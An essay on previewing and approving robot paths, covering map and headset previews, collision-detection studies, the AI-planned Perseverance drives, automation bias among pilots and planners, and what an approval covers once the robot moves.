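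All of these methods treat the outcome of a path as known, but a robot that enters a crowded corridor may get through easily or may have to stop several times. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) simulates each possible action 50 times among moving pedestrians and records results such as the smallest clearance and the number of collisions. It then compares a learner that assumes people judge by the average outcome with one that lets them weight unlikely outcomes more or less heavily than their probabilities imply. The second assumption seems more realistic for safety, since many people would accept a slower route to avoid even a slight chance of a collision. The users in this experiment were also simulated.

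*CHOP* (2026) uses people's choices between paths to retrain a neural network that steers the robot from camera images. People compare alternative trajectories for the same scene, including the one the robot actually drove. This could correct habits that no region drawn on a map describes, such as passing too close to obstacles, but unwanted changes would be harder to find. A supervisor can read through a list of 21 rules with their learned weights and put back one that should never have changed. With a retrained network, the supervisor would have to look for unwanted changes by testing how the robot drives.

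## Previewing a path and finding its errors

A reviewer can judge a path only by what the preview shows. Every kind of preview omits something, and even a careful reviewer will miss an error in what it omits.

### A line on the map

The simplest preview is a line drawn over the stored map. It shows which corridors the robot will use and which marked regions it will cross, so a reviewer can quickly catch a wrong destination or a forgotten closure. It is much worse at showing whether the robot will fit along the path.

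The line usually marks the track of one point near the middle of the robot. Suppose a cart is 1.2 m long and 0.8 m wide. It needs 0.8 m of width to drive straight, but its corners sweep a circle 1.44 m across when it turns on the spot. It can therefore drive through a 1.2 m aisle but can't turn around in it, and the line doesn't show this. A better display shades the swept area, which is all the floor the robot's body will pass over.

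The shaded area still shows only where the robot would go if it followed the planned path exactly. To allow for errors in position and steering, the display can widen the area by the same kind of safety margin that forbidden regions need.

A map from a laser scanner also lacks height information. It records only what the laser hit at one height, so a table can appear as four dots with free floor between them. A low robot may fit underneath, but one with a tall load will hit the tabletop. A reviewer can prevent that collision only by recognizing the four dots as a table.

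The line also doesn't show what the robot can see along the way. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) points out that displays of a robot's plans don't directly help people understand the limits of its field of view. Someone could approve a route past a blind corner, assuming the robot will notice people coming around it.

### Adding the time

If two robots' paths cross on the map, the robots may collide there or reach the crossing a minute apart. An animation that moves a symbol for each robot along its path at the planned speed can show which will happen.

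Watching all four warehouse routes at normal speed, though, would take a reviewer 310 seconds, or just over five minutes. At ten times that speed it would take 31 seconds, but a 2-second near miss would be over in 0.2 seconds. Reading clock times printed along the line is faster than watching the routes, and a slider lets the reviewer stop at the crossing.

An animation also needs a trajectory. If the planner has produced only a path, the display has to use an assumed speed, so the real robot may reach the crossing earlier or later than its symbol does.

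### A virtual robot in the real room

A mixed-reality headset draws the planned motion over the reviewer's view of the real room. The reviewer can walk around this preview and compare it with the furniture, including objects missing from the map. Most of the evidence on these previews comes from robot arms, whose movements are hard to judge on a flat screen.

In *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) built a preview of this kind for an industrial robot arm. The user sets a goal for the robot's hand and says "plan", and the headset shows the planned motion. The user then says "move" to approve it or asks for another plan. The planner samples at random, so the next plan will almost certainly be different.

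The team considered four ways of drawing the motion. An animation shows all of it, but early users had to watch the loop several times. Drawing every position of the arm at once looks cluttered and slows the headset down. A line along the path of the robot's hand is easy to draw but leaves out the elbow, which can also hit things. The team chose a trail of separate arm positions that runs from light to dark blue to show the direction of movement.

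A trail like this has gaps. If there are 10 cm of empty space between two of the drawn arms, a post 5 cm thick can stand there without touching either, although the moving arm will hit it. A floor plan has the same problem if the display draws the robot's outline only every metre or two.

*ReachVox* (2025), which presents a virtual-reality system for positioning a workpiece within reach of a robot arm, reports that previewing the motion with a virtual robot helped people see how much space the arm would take up and decide what position was safe. The study was a pilot with six participants.

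### How many collisions people find

Rosen and colleagues also tested whether people can spot a bad motion before it happens. The experiment is now historical, since they first published it in 2017 and used an early Microsoft HoloLens headset, but it measured error detection directly, which few later studies of previews do.

Thirty-two novices judged 14 motions of a robot arm over a table covered in blocks. The participants didn't know that half of the motions hit a block. They judged the same motions in three ways. In one, they watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision. In the other two, the arm stayed still and they inspected the planned motion on a desktop monitor or through the headset.

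| | Watching the arm | Monitor | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motions judged correctly | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Time per motion | not comparable | 19.4 s | 12.0 s |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 37 | 42 | 35 |
| Felt able to predict collisions (1–7) | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 |

People were more accurate with the headset than with the monitor and took 38% less time. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, the 2017 version by Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, gives the saving as 62%, but by its own averages people took 62% as long with the headset as with the monitor.

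Someone who called every motion a collision would have scored 50% and caught all the real ones. The sensitivity measure corrects for such habits:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of colliding motions that the person labels as collisions, F is the share of safe motions they label that way, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A person who guesses scores zero. Headset users scored about twice as high as monitor users, so they weren't just more willing to report collisions.

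The monitor result matters more for mobile robots, because most people who approve their routes use an ordinary screen. The monitor was not significantly better than watching the arm with a finger on the stop button, in either accuracy or sensitivity. Everyone had watched the arm perform the same 14 motions first, so any benefit from practice should have helped the monitor.

The result is less discouraging for floor plans for two reasons. A flat map loses less information about a robot that drives on a flat floor than about an arm that moves in three dimensions. The monitor also showed the blocks as a point cloud from a single depth camera, while headset users saw the real blocks, so some of the headset's advantage may come from a better view of the obstacles rather than of the motion.

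The headset covered only a small part of the wearer's view and did not hide the parts of the virtual arm that were behind real objects, which makes depth harder to judge. After long use, the virtual arm drifted several centimetres from its correct position. A reviewer can't rely on such a display to tell a 3 cm gap from a collision.

Even with the headset, people misjudged about one motion in four. In practice, collisions should be much rarer than in this experiment. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 planned motions would collide, and a reviewer judges both colliding and safe motions correctly 76% of the time. The reviewer would catch about 8 of the 10 collisions, reducing the collision rate from 1% of all motions to about 0.3% of approved ones. But the reviewer would also reject about 238 of the 990 safe motions, which the site would have to replan. Software is better at checking for collisions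 with known obstacles, so human review is more useful for errors that the software can't detect.

### Newer previews, mostly without user tests

Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2025), in *ERUPT*, present an open-source headset system for planning the motions of robot arms. It lets the user change the planner's model of the room from inside the preview:

1. The user places a virtual arm in the room with the help of a printed marker, and drags its hand to the goal.
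2. The user adds virtual obstacles, for example where a machine will later stand or where a person is likely to be. These work as no-go zones.
3. The planning software computes a motion that avoids them, and the virtual arm performs it.
4. The user moves an obstacle and asks for a new plan, or presses a button to send the motion to the real arm.

A reviewer who dislikes a motion can correct the rule behind it, and the corrected rule also applies to the next plan. If the reviewer could only approve or reject the path, the planner might repeat the mistake.

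The preview is only useful if the headset and the planner are working from the same obstacles. Ngui and colleagues measured how long it takes for a change to reach the planner and for a confirmation to come back. A simple box took 38 milliseconds on average, while a shape made of 20,000 triangles took 1.7 seconds. They consider it unlikely that a user would request a plan before the update arrives.

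ERUPT handles only stationary obstacles, so a preview can't show the arm meeting someone who walks past. The team demonstrated the system in simulation and on a real arm but did no user study, so there is no evidence yet on whether people find more errors with it than with a screen.

*ROS2MR* (Berrezueta-Guzman, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a preview can differ from the plan it is supposed to show. Its software converts planned arm motions into files that a headset can play at 30 frames per second. A plan lists joint positions with times, and sometimes speeds, so the software has to fill in the movement between them.

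The team tested this with an eight-second motion. When the plan included speeds, the converted positions were almost exactly right. When it contained only five positions and no speeds, the software joined them with straight lines and was off by up to 2.4 degrees. On an arm with an 85 cm reach, an error of that size at the shoulder moves the hand by about 3.6 cm.

This error doesn't always mislead the reviewer. A common ROS 2 controller, when given only positions, also joins them with straight lines, so the real arm would make the same movement as the preview. The movements can differ when the controller uses information that the preview doesn't. For example, the controller can use accelerations to shape the movement, but ROS2MR doesn't.

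The conversion also removes any delay before the first movement. This is harmless for one arm working alone, but if two robots share a space and one is supposed to wait 2 seconds for the other, the preview could show a collision that won't happen or miss one that will. If the gripper opens or closes between two frames, that movement can disappear too.

These were all tests of the converted files. Berrezueta-Guzman and colleagues didn't run the motions on a real robot, measure the timing in the headset or test whether users noticed errors.

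### Previewing a robot that decides as it goes

Some robots have no complete plan to approve. A learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images into movements, may choose only the next second or two of motion at a time. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), a preview for robot arms controlled by such policies.

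The policy predicts the next 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds of motion at 20 steps per second. The headset draws them as two coloured trails, one for each tip of the gripper. After 10 steps, the policy makes a new prediction that replaces the rest of the old one. Under the policy's control, the robot carries out only the first half second of each preview, and the remaining second may change.

The robot keeps moving unless the operator holds a trigger to take over, so the operator doesn't approve each prediction. If an error first appears at the far end of the preview, the operator has up to 1.5 seconds to react. If it first appears in the first third, they have less than half a second, which may be too short to understand the motion and respond. The trails also don't show where the rest of the arm will be, so the operator can't tell from them that the elbow is about to hit something.

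Jiang and colleagues used PHIL to collect corrections for retraining the policies. Operators corrected the robot in five sessions with the preview and five without it. The team retrained a policy on each set of corrections and gave it 25 attempts at each of four tasks. They used two training methods: one trained the policy to copy the operator's corrections, and the other also trained it to avoid the predictions that the operator had rejected.

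| Task success after retraining | Copying: no preview | Copying: preview | Copying and avoiding: no preview | Copying and avoiding: preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a banana | 56% | 56% | 48% | 56% |
| Folding a towel | 48% | 40% | 36% | 68% |
| Putting a carrot in a pot | 24% | 28% | 24% | 52% |
| Putting a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 16% | 40% |

The preview gave no consistent benefit with the copying method. It helped on every task when the policy also learned from rejected predictions, although the 8-point gain on the banana task was only two more successes in 25 attempts.

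The policies' later behaviour is a better clue to whether operators acted early. Policies trained to copy corrections made without a preview often performed recovery movements when they hadn't made a mistake. They did this 214 times in 120 successful runs, compared with 21 times for policies trained on corrections made with the preview. Operators with the preview probably stepped in before the mistake, so their corrections contained fewer recoveries for the policy to copy.

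PHIL shows that previews can help people produce better training data, but this is only indirect evidence that people reliably catch errors. Jiang and colleagues didn't report how many upcoming errors the operators noticed, how many they missed, or how often they took over when the robot was doing fine.

### Simulation and the drives on Mars

A full simulation runs the planned commands on a model of the robot and its surroundings. It can reveal that the robot will slip, tip over or fail to make a turn, which a line or a simple animation would not show. But it depends on its model of the surroundings. If a warehouse simulator uses the same map as the planner, a pallet missing from the map will also be missing from the simulation.

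NASA engineers combined simulation with human review when an AI model planned two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. In planetary exploration, the known map comes largely from orbit. A signal from Earth takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody can stop it in time if it heads for a hazard. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

Human planners normally study the terrain and lay out waypoints, the fixed points that the rover drives to in turn. For these drives, Anthropic's Claude did most of that work. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe the process:

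1. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover.
2. The model identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features from orbital images and data on the slope of the ground.
3. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticized its own work and revised the waypoints. It also wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.
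4. The engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions and possible hazards.
5. They reviewed the route, made minor changes and sent it to Mars.

Perseverance drove 210 m on December 8, 2025 and 246 m on December 10.

Anthropic describes one of the changes, in which the rover's drivers divided the route at a narrow corridor more precisely than the model had. They used images taken from the ground, which the model hadn't been given. These showed the sand ripples on either side of the corridor more clearly than the orbital images did.

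The drivers improved the plan because they had information that the model lacked, much as a warehouse supervisor knows about a closed aisle. Even a more careful model could not have found the same detail without the images. Neither account reports that the simulation flagged the ripples. A recent photograph of the narrowest passage may be more useful to a reviewer of any robot's path than a more polished animation of the robot driving through it.

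The drives depended more on people than JPL's announcement suggests. The announcement describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", from the same images and data those planners use. But Anthropic reports that the model lacked the ground images, and the map in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that human drivers set the first stretch of the December 10 drive, using images from the rover.

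The same map shows "keep-in zones" around the route, which are the reverse of forbidden regions. The rover's self-driving software, AutoNav, may choose a path between waypoints but has to stay inside these zones. The reviewers therefore approved waypoints and an area around them, and the rover chose its exact track on Mars.

It is hard to judge the AI's plan by the outcome because AutoNav maps hazards as the rover drives and steers around them. It might have avoided a hazard that poor waypoints led the rover towards. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), Perseverance has used AutoNav for more than 90% of the distance it has driven, and has covered up to 412 m in a single Martian day. A 246 m drive is well within what the rover does with waypoints chosen by people.

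Soft ground is harder for software to judge than rocks, because a map of the terrain's shape doesn't show how firmly the wheels will grip. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) uses images from Perseverance and the response of its wheels and suspension to train a network that rates terrain by its appearance. A planner then adds these ratings to a costmap based on shape. The tests with a real rover took place on Earth, mainly on flat ground with large rocks, so they don't show whether the method would recognize dangerous sand.

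Engineers can also examine a drive afterwards. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* presents an animation, made from data recorded on December 10, that helps planners understand why the rover chose one path over the others. It could also help reviewers predict how the rover will behave between waypoints on later drives.

The two drives can't show that the review made the rover safer, because nobody drove the unedited route. The ripples on it might have trapped the rover or made no difference. The engineers also didn't have human planners prepare the same drives for comparison, so their estimate that the AI will halve planning time is only a forecast.

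Two successes are also weak evidence, because if one drive in three failed, two in a row would still succeed 44% of the time. To measure how well the reviewers catch errors, JPL could plant known faults in some routes, as Rosen and colleagues did with their colliding motions, and count how many the reviewers find. The test should use routine drives, because the engineers knew these would be the first AI-planned drives on another planet and probably checked them more closely than they would check the two-hundredth.

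## When reviewers accept a bad path

Someone checking their two-hundredth route may approve a bad path even with a clear preview. Automation bias can cause this in two ways. The reviewer may follow a suggestion despite contrary information, such as a message that an aisle is closed, or may miss a problem because the software gave no warning.

A suggested route changes which parts of the map people examine and what they ask themselves about it. An experiment with airline pilots suggests that this, rather than laziness, is why reviewers accept a bad path.

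### Thirty pilots and three versions of a planner

In the early 1990s, Smith, McCoy and colleagues studied how pilots change a flight plan when a storm is in the way (*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*). Aircraft mostly fly along set airways between fixed waypoints, so the task resembles choosing a robot's route through a network of corridors. The planning software relied on a weather forecast much as a robot's planner relies on its map.

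The 30 pilots came from eight airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of flying. Ten used each version of the software:

- **Sketching:** the pilot clicked on waypoints to build a route, and the computer filled in altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
- **On request:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic:** the computer also suggested a route at the start of each case, chosen to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain.

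All three versions offered the same weather displays. The pilots thought aloud as they worked through four cases, always in the same order.

| Case | Computer's suggestion | Chose it: sketching | Chose it: on request | Chose it: automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Reasonable, but close to the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Good | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
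| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Reasonable | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

For the Oakland and Albuquerque flights, the counts include any similar route that passed the storm on the computer's side.

Smith and colleagues chose the San Antonio case because the computer's suggestion was poor. Thunderstorms covered much of the way, and the suggested eastern route ran between two severe storms that could easily grow and merge. The software treated the forecast as certain, so it classified the gap as safe.

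The strict limits made the problem worse. The computer returned the eastern route when a pilot asked for no turbulence and no rain, but it returned a much better route to the west when a pilot allowed a little of each. A robot planner can likewise choose a bad path if a user closes every mildly undesirable area and leaves only a narrow gap that the map wrongly shows as clear.

Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version accepted the eastern route, compared with one of the ten who sketched. The report's statement that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan is based on these counts. With groups this small, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time, so the ratio is not a reliable estimate. The automatic group had also just received two usable suggestions, which may have made them more willing to accept a third.

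The Portland case gives firmer evidence that suggestions influence choices. Nine of ten pilots in each group with computer help took the computer's route, while six of the ten who sketched stayed farther from the storm. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both choices were reasonable, however, so the case doesn't show that the suggestions caused harm.

### How a suggestion changes what people examine

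The think-aloud recordings help explain the Portland result. Pilots who sketched had to choose each waypoint in turn. At one waypoint, they could turn south towards the destination or continue east, and they zoomed in on that part of the map to decide. They noticed that the southern turn passed close to the forecast storm, and began to ask what would happen if the storm moved.

Eighteen of the 20 pilots with computer help never looked closely at that choice. They viewed the suggested route on a map of the whole country and decided it looked fine. Nearly everyone in all three groups opened the radar display, so they hadn't ignored the weather. But only five of the ten pilots in the automatic group displayed the airways, compared with all ten in the sketching group.

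Similarly, a warehouse reviewer who is shown a finished path may check only that it reaches the right station and stays out of the marked areas. If they had to choose a direction at each junction, they might remember that the left-hand aisle fills with pallets before lunch.

In the San Antonio case, though, the pilots with the automatic version explored more than the others. Nine of the ten worked out routes on both sides of the storms, compared with five of those who sketched and three of those who could request a route. Four still accepted the poor suggestion.

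Several of these pilots rejected a western route only because they found moderate turbulence on its last third. They then went back to the computer's eastern route by default, without considering how the storms beside it might develop, so they did not compare the two routes evenly. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

Smith and colleagues therefore reject "overreliance" as an explanation. These pilots did check, but they didn't ask the same questions about both routes. The pilot who sketched the eastern route made a different mistake by choosing it one waypoint at a time and never comparing east with west as a whole. He too said afterwards that west was clearly better.

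Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Dispatchers plan flights from the ground, so their job is closer to a robot supervisor's. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) draw on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. They conclude that a suggestion shown early in a person's own evaluation can change how that person understands the situation and judges the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

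### Better routes and less understanding

Suggestions also have benefits. On the Oakland flight, four of the ten pilots who sketched took a southern route that used about 3% more fuel and took 8 minutes longer. Three of the ten had never opened the wind display and didn't realize the southern route faced strong headwinds.

Marquez and Cummings (2008), in *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration*, measured the benefit and a possible drawback. Their 27 participants, mostly graduate students, planned astronaut walks across a real area of the Moon. Each path had to pass through a specified area and have the best possible lighting, which depends on the angle of the sun, the slope of the ground and, in the harder version of the task, the direction of travel.

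In the manual condition, people placed every waypoint and the software calculated the path's cost. In the automatic condition, they placed one waypoint in the required area and the planner computed the lowest-cost path through it. After each trial, they answered two questions about what they had just seen, such as how the cost would change if the sun moved.

| Average result | Manual | Automatic |
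|---|---|---|
| Cost above the best path, simpler formula | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| Cost above the best path, harder formula | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Time per path | 242 s | 162 s |
| Questions answered correctly, out of 4 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Marquez and Cummings report a time saving of about 1.5 minutes, although the difference between their averages is 79 seconds. The share of people who answered at least three of the four questions correctly fell from 81% to 41%. With the planner's help, people mostly generated new paths instead of adjusting the ones they had, so they learned less about what made one path worse than another.

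The manual trials always came first, so practice may explain some of the time saved. It doesn't readily explain why people understood less.

Marquez and Cummings also describe automation bias in this experiment, but they didn't test for it directly. The planner never made a mistake, so accepting its path was sensible, and participants had no bad path to notice. The lower scores only suggest that people would be worse at noticing one.

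Time pressure may also affect whether reviewers accept a bad path. Marquez and Cummings summarize an experiment by Johnson and colleagues in which people had between 20 and 125 seconds to revise a route. Full automation helped most when they had less than 30 seconds, and its advantage generally shrank as they got more time. At around one minute, people did worse with more automation. People with the most automation also changed the route less often, even though the planner's route wasn't the best available.

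### Knowing that the planner is wrong

A reviewer who knows the software is faulty can still have trouble correcting for it. In Cummings, Marquez and Roy's *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, 34 people built lunar paths themselves while the software displayed the cost of each one. The researchers made the costs inaccurate in two of the six trials. They warned participants beforehand and showed them examples of how large the errors could be.

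When the costs were accurate, only 2% of the submitted paths were worse than the person's first attempt. When the costs were inaccurate, 6 of the 34 people (18%) made their path worse in the trial that minimized walking time, by 17% on average. In the other trial, which combined energy use and sunlight, 12 people (35%) made their path worse, but by only 3% on average.

The study shows a danger in letting reviewers adjust a route using the planner's own figures, though it doesn't measure how readily people approve a machine's suggestion, because the participants were editing their own paths. Suppose a robot's map lacks a new set of doors, so the display shows a corridor as 20 seconds faster than it is. A reviewer who drags the path into that corridor, probably without the warning the participants had, will see the displayed time improve while the real trip gets slower.

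### Acceptance rates

Automation bias can't be measured just by counting how often people accept suggestions. During a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of the changes suggested by a route-planning program called Flyways, according to Aerospace America. This suggests that professionals don't accept everything a computer offers, but it doesn't show whether they rejected the right suggestions.

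To find out whether reviewers can tell good paths from bad ones, a study must measure both how often they accept good suggestions and how often they reject bad ones. In the flight-planning experiment, the computer's route was acceptable in the first two cases, and the automatic group accepted it in 19 of 20 decisions. When the route was poor, they rejected it in 6 of 10. They could therefore partly tell the difference, but a 40% failure rate on dangerous routes would be far too high for a final safety check.

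A site can measure both rates by mixing faulty routes with good ones in a simulated shift. Some faults should be ones that only the reviewer could know about, such as a route through an area announced as closed at the morning briefing.

### Asking for the reviewer's own route first

Only one of the ten pilots who sketched chose the poor route to San Antonio, and those ten never saw a computer suggestion. The result seems to favour making reviewers draw a route before they see the computer's, but the experiment compared two ways of planning and didn't directly test combining them.

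Some indirect evidence supports it. *Weasel*, a paper on military planning software by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, reports that Smith, McCoy and Layton found a weaker effect when people explored the problem before seeing the computer's solution. Making people ask for a suggestion seems to do little on its own, since three of ten pilots accepted the poor route when they could request a suggestion and four of ten did when it appeared automatically.

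Sketching also takes effort and can produce bad routes. Two pilots made six attempts each on the San Antonio flight, and another flew all the way around the storms, using 24% more fuel than the better western route. In Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans*, someone involved with Flyways estimates that a person would need 30 to 40 minutes to devise one of its routes.

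Few sites would have time for a full sketch on every delivery. In a lighter version, the reviewer would tap the corridor they expect the robot to use before seeing the planner's path. If the path uses a different corridor, the reviewer would know what to investigate. The tap would take a couple of seconds, but the method needs testing, because after a few hundred deliveries people may tap the usual corridor without thinking.

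### Showing alternatives

Smith and colleagues suggest that the computer should show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They didn't test this, and they warn that people might consider only the routes shown and miss a better one.

In the San Antonio case, four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose badly, even though nine had already worked out an alternative. Seeing a second route isn't enough to prevent a bad choice if people judge it more strictly than the first.

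The display could help by showing the same facts for every candidate, including what would happen if conditions changed. But comparing candidates won't reveal an error they all share. If the map is missing a wall, every candidate the planner generates may pass through that wall.

### Exposing the planner's assumptions

In both lunar studies, some participants saw the planner's calculations as a map coloured by the lowest cost of reaching the goal from each point. In the 2008 study, the colouring made no significant difference to path costs or the number of correct answers, and it had no overall effect on time. Some participants said they didn't know how to use it.

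In the later study, the coloured map again had no overall effect. It may have helped in the walking-time trials, where people who had it made smaller errors after hearing that the costs were inaccurate, while those with ordinary contour lines didn't improve significantly. This is weak evidence, because it was one favourable result among many comparisons.

More visible figures can even distract people. Participants made their largest errors when minimizing walking time, although two of the other formulas were more complicated. Cummings and colleagues think this happened because a graph jumped with every small change to the path, leading people to keep adjusting the route without getting closer to the best one.

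The coloured map shows the result of the planner's calculation but not which of its inputs might be wrong. A pilot looking at the eastern route needed to know that it was safe only if the storms developed exactly as forecast. A robot interface could state the planner's assumptions, for example "assumes the doors by bay 3 are open; last confirmed on Monday". The reviewer could check that statement, whereas with a coloured map they mostly have to trust the calculation. None of these studies tested a message of this kind.

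### Reviewing only high-risk paths

A site could approve routine paths automatically and focus the reviewer's attention on the risky ones. Smith and colleagues propose a similar approach for flights, in which software warns the pilot when a suggested route comes too close to a developing problem, or withholds the suggestion, but they report no test of it.

Filtering paths before review improves on checking everything only if the filter finds enough of the bad ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of bad paths when skimming 200 paths a day, and 60% of the bad paths they see when studying only 20. The filter then has to include more than half of all the bad paths in those 20 for the site to catch more than before.

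The planner's risk score is a poor basis for choosing which paths to review. The computer forecast no turbulence or rain on the eastern route to San Antonio, so a filter using the same forecast would have passed it as safe. The filter needs information from outside the planner. It could select paths that cross an area where robots have recently had to stop, or that differ from the routes robots have taken before. It should also send the reviewer a few ordinary paths at random, because otherwise nobody will learn what it misses.

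### From pilots to robot operators

The flight-planning result probably holds for robot operators too, though the size of the effect probably differs. The pilots made their mistake when they saw a complete route on a map, the software treated an uncertain picture of the world as fact, and they had relevant knowledge that the software lacked. None of these conditions is specific to aircraft, and a warehouse supervisor reviewing a robot's path faces them too.

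Experience probably won't protect the supervisor completely, since pilots with thousands of hours made these mistakes. There is still some dispute about how far laboratory findings on automation apply to real workplaces. *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) cites a meta-analysis in which a higher degree of automation improved performance when the automation worked and harmed it more when the automation failed. The paper was a reply to Jamieson and Skraaning, who had questioned whether this pattern holds in complex real-world settings.

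The robot reviewer's job should be easier in some ways. A building has fewer plausible routes than the sky over Texas, and the suggestion had no clear effect in the Albuquerque case, where pilots mainly had to choose a side of one isolated storm. A robot can also stop and wait at a closed door, so many bad paths waste only time.

The pilots also knew that each of the four unusual situations they studied needed a decision, and they had about an hour and a half for all four. A robot supervisor may approve dozens of ordinary deliveries between other tasks, and nothing marks the one that needs attention. The acceptance rate in a busy warehouse could therefore be higher than 4 in 10.

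## What an approval covers once the robot moves

A reviewer who approves a path has checked one plan at one moment. The robot may leave that path a few seconds later, and whether the approval covers the new path depends on what the reviewer agreed to.

### Why the robot leaves the approved path

Suppose a supervisor approves route B, which takes the robot across the warehouse in 75 seconds. The map may already be out of date if somebody has left a pallet in the aisle, which the robot will detect only at close range. A person may also step in front of the robot, which then either waits and reaches every later point behind schedule, or steers around the person and leaves the approved route. If the site has put its forbidden regions only in the global costmap, that detour can take the robot through one.

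The rules can also change during the trip. In Chae and colleagues' work, operators can close a zone for half an hour. If the closure ends while the robot is driving the long way around, the next plan may use the reopened shortcut, which nobody has reviewed. A closure that starts during the trip is more dangerous. If a supervisor approves a route at 11:59 that reaches the canteen corridor 70 seconds later, the robot will arrive after the lunchtime closure starts at noon. A planner that checks only the rules in force at the start will miss this conflict.

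Even if the rules don't change, the approved path may soon be replaced. Nav2's default setup computes a new path about once a second while the robot drives, so a 75-second trip involves about 75 paths. If the reviewer approves only the first, they never see the rest. Most will be almost the same as the first, but one may take the robot down a different aisle.

### A trajectory, a corridor or a set of rules

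A designer can let the person approve an exact trajectory, in which case any significant departure from it in place or time needs a new request. The person can instead approve a corridor, a band of floor around the path where the robot may wait or sidestep. Or they can approve only the drawn rules, and then any path that obeys them is approved.

A corridor has to be wide enough for ordinary errors. The steering and position errors used earlier for safety margins, 14 cm and 10 cm, combine to about 17 cm on each side. For a robot 44 cm wide, a corridor narrower than about 78 cm would therefore trigger requests because of ordinary errors alone. A corridor 1.5 m wide leaves another 36 cm on each side for sidesteps.

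Suppose a site runs 200 trips a day like the one on route B, a 37.5 m route that the robot drives at 0.5 m/s. On 60 trips the robot has to wait briefly or move slightly aside, on eight a blocked aisle forces it to take a different route, and on one no permitted route remains.

| What the person approves | New requests per day | Floor the robot may use | What the person has not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
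| Exact trajectory | 69 | about 17 m² | How people and vehicles near the line will move |
| Corridor 1.5 m wide | 9 | about 56 m² | Sidesteps and arrival times as well |
| Drawn rules | 1 | all permitted floor, perhaps 1,000 m² | The route itself as well |

If each request takes 20 seconds to answer, the supervisor spends 23 minutes a day on requests when the approval covers an exact trajectory and 3 minutes when it covers a corridor. Frequent requests also make people more likely to accept the next one without checking. The daily request counts are invented, but their order will be the same wherever the corridor stays inside the drawn rules, because a robot that breaks the rules has then also left the corridor.

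A less obvious drawback of approving only the rules is that the supervisor gets no chance to object to a particular path. For example, a supervisor might expect pallets in an aisle before lunch but never have drawn a rule about it, so they couldn't object to a path through that aisle.

For routine deliveries, a corridor seems the best compromise, provided the software removes any forbidden areas of floor from it. The Perseverance rover's keep-in zones work in a similar way. *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) mentions a version for road vehicles by Schitz and colleagues, in which the vehicle computes its own trajectory inside a collision-free corridor. A direct comparison of the three kinds of approval with real operators would be better evidence than this arithmetic, but there doesn't seem to be one.

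### Replaying exactly what the reviewer saw

StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a system that holds the robot to an exact trajectory. The team tested it on simulated robot arms, and the reviewer is an AI model, not a person. It works like this:

1. The model describes a whole sequence of movements, such as reaching for an object, gripping it, lifting it and putting it down.
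2. The software plans the complete sequence and draws it on the camera image, with durations and estimated clearances. If it can't plan one part, nothing moves.
3. Once the model accepts the preview, the software replays that trajectory without replanning.
4. After each movement, the software compares the gripper's position with the preview. By default, a difference of more than 10 mm or 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) stops the arm.
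5. The model receives a new camera image and a report of which movement failed, by how much, and which movements did not run. It can then preview a new motion from there.

In the report's illustration, a finger lands on the rim of a basket as the arm lowers an object. The arm stops before the gripper opens, and the model plans a higher route over the rim.

This prevents an unseen replanned path from reaching the robot. But the model can skip the review to save a call, so a preview may exist that the model never inspected.

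With GPT-6 Astra as the model, Auriga succeeded in 57.7% of 6,300 attempts at 42 kinds of task, compared with 22.5% for a reference interface using the same model. Auriga also has better object measurement and arm control, among other improvements, so the gain can't all be attributed to the preview.

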